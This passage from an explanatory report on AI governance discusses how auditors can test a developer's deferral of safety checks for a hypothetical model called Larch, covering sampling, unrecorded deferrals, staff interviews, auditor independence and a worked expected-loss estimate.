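| Automatic stop | Records of past stops | Stage an alert, leave it unanswered and time the shutdown |
| Signatories | Approval emails, pay terms and meeting minutes | Check that everyone signed before first use, and look for objections that nobody resolved |
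| Second deferral | Deferral register and ancestry record | Search for earlier deferrals of the same test under other names |

The approval is specific enough for an auditor to test each clause directly. Most safety frameworks are vaguer. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest turning each commitment into concrete controls, then testing a random selection of them. If a clause said only "adequate monitoring", the auditor would first have to agree with the company on what that meant, or report that nobody could tell whether the company had complied.

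Auditing a random sample saves time when a company has hundreds of controls, but it works poorly for deferrals, which should be few. Suppose the developer granted 40 deferrals in a year and 4 of them lacked a valid signature. An auditor who examined 10 at random would have a 30 per cent chance of missing all 4. It would be better to check the signatures and dates on all 40 and save the slower live tests for the riskiest.

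#### Finding deferrals that nobody recorded

An auditor who starts from the register will find only the deferrals that someone wrote down. The more serious cases may be missing, like the Navy programmes that skipped entry criteria without requesting waivers. The auditor should start instead from events that leave a trace, such as the first time an employee outside the test team prompted each model. For each event, the auditor can look for a completed check or an approval dated before it. If neither exists, the team deferred the check without permission.

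Gomez and colleagues recommend an unscheduled review when a company deploys a model without a required safety sign-off. They say a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, but Larch's approval lasts only three. Even if the review began on the first day, the deferral would end before the auditor reported. For short deferrals, the developer also needs automatic checks that run throughout, such as a daily comparison of the account list with the twenty approved names. Gomez and colleagues warn that people must maintain and check these tools, since a faulty one could wrongly report for weeks that there are no problems.

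Slow reviews are also the reason for the clause on keeping logs. An eight-week review that started when the approval expired would finish 77 days after first use, so a 30-day limit would be far too short. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which a company deleted key conversation data under its normal rules before investigators could use it. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example 90 days. That would be only just enough here and would not cover sessions that the monitor failed to flag.

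#### Asking the staff

If people feel able to talk, interviews might reveal things that logs will not, such as an engineer copying Larch's output by hand into a production system or a signatory agreeing under pressure. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons people may not feel able to talk, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, and shared rewards that depend on a launch. They recommend private interviews and anonymous reporting.

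Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Larch's developer would need the same arrangement, because a complaint about a deferral would most likely go to the head of safety, who granted it.

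#### Outside auditors

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can influence internal auditors informally, that audits slow people down, and that few candidates know both AI and auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit brings in outside specialists as needed. They recommend a cooling-off period before anyone who moves from the safety team into audit examines controls they helped to design.

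Outside auditors also have conflicts of interest. Homewood and colleagues warn that an audit firm may go easy on a large client it wants to keep, especially if it also sells that client other services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. If that access includes records of who used which model and when, METR could look for unrecorded deferrals without asking for each log.

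Some auditors will see less evidence, and professional standards allow them to offer "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" expected of a full audit. An auditor who saw only Larch's approval form and the signatories' emails could say that the paperwork was in order. The audit report should state plainly that the auditor did not test the monitor, because readers will otherwise assume that someone did.

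*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that audits work much better when companies have to make significant public claims that an auditor can verify. Each quarter, a developer could publish how many deferrals it granted, how many it extended and how many ended in refusal. An outside auditor could check these numbers, and they would reveal little of use to an attacker.

#### Judging whether the decision was a good one

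An approval can pass every test in the table and still have been a mistake. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Its risk reports go a little further by discussing whether past decisions to use certain models internally still look reasonable given what the company has since learned.

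An internal auditor could do this for every deferral by comparing the estimates in the approval with what happened. If the head of safety expected the test environment on 12 March and it arrived in April, the same team's next forecast deserves less trust. If the full test found a fault that the rough test had missed, that is a little evidence about *s*₁.

The most valuable number to track is *k*, the share of failed late checks that stop the release, because approvers have a strong incentive to overestimate it. Suppose the auditor finds 20 failed late checks, 11 of which stopped the release. The estimate is then 0.55, which is the break-even point between late-only and early-only in the worked example. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about a third and three-quarters. At a third, the late-only plan would have an expected loss of about $4.2 million, compared with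 $3.3 million for early-only. A developer with that record should not let a late check replace an early one until its late gate has stopped a larger share of failed releases.
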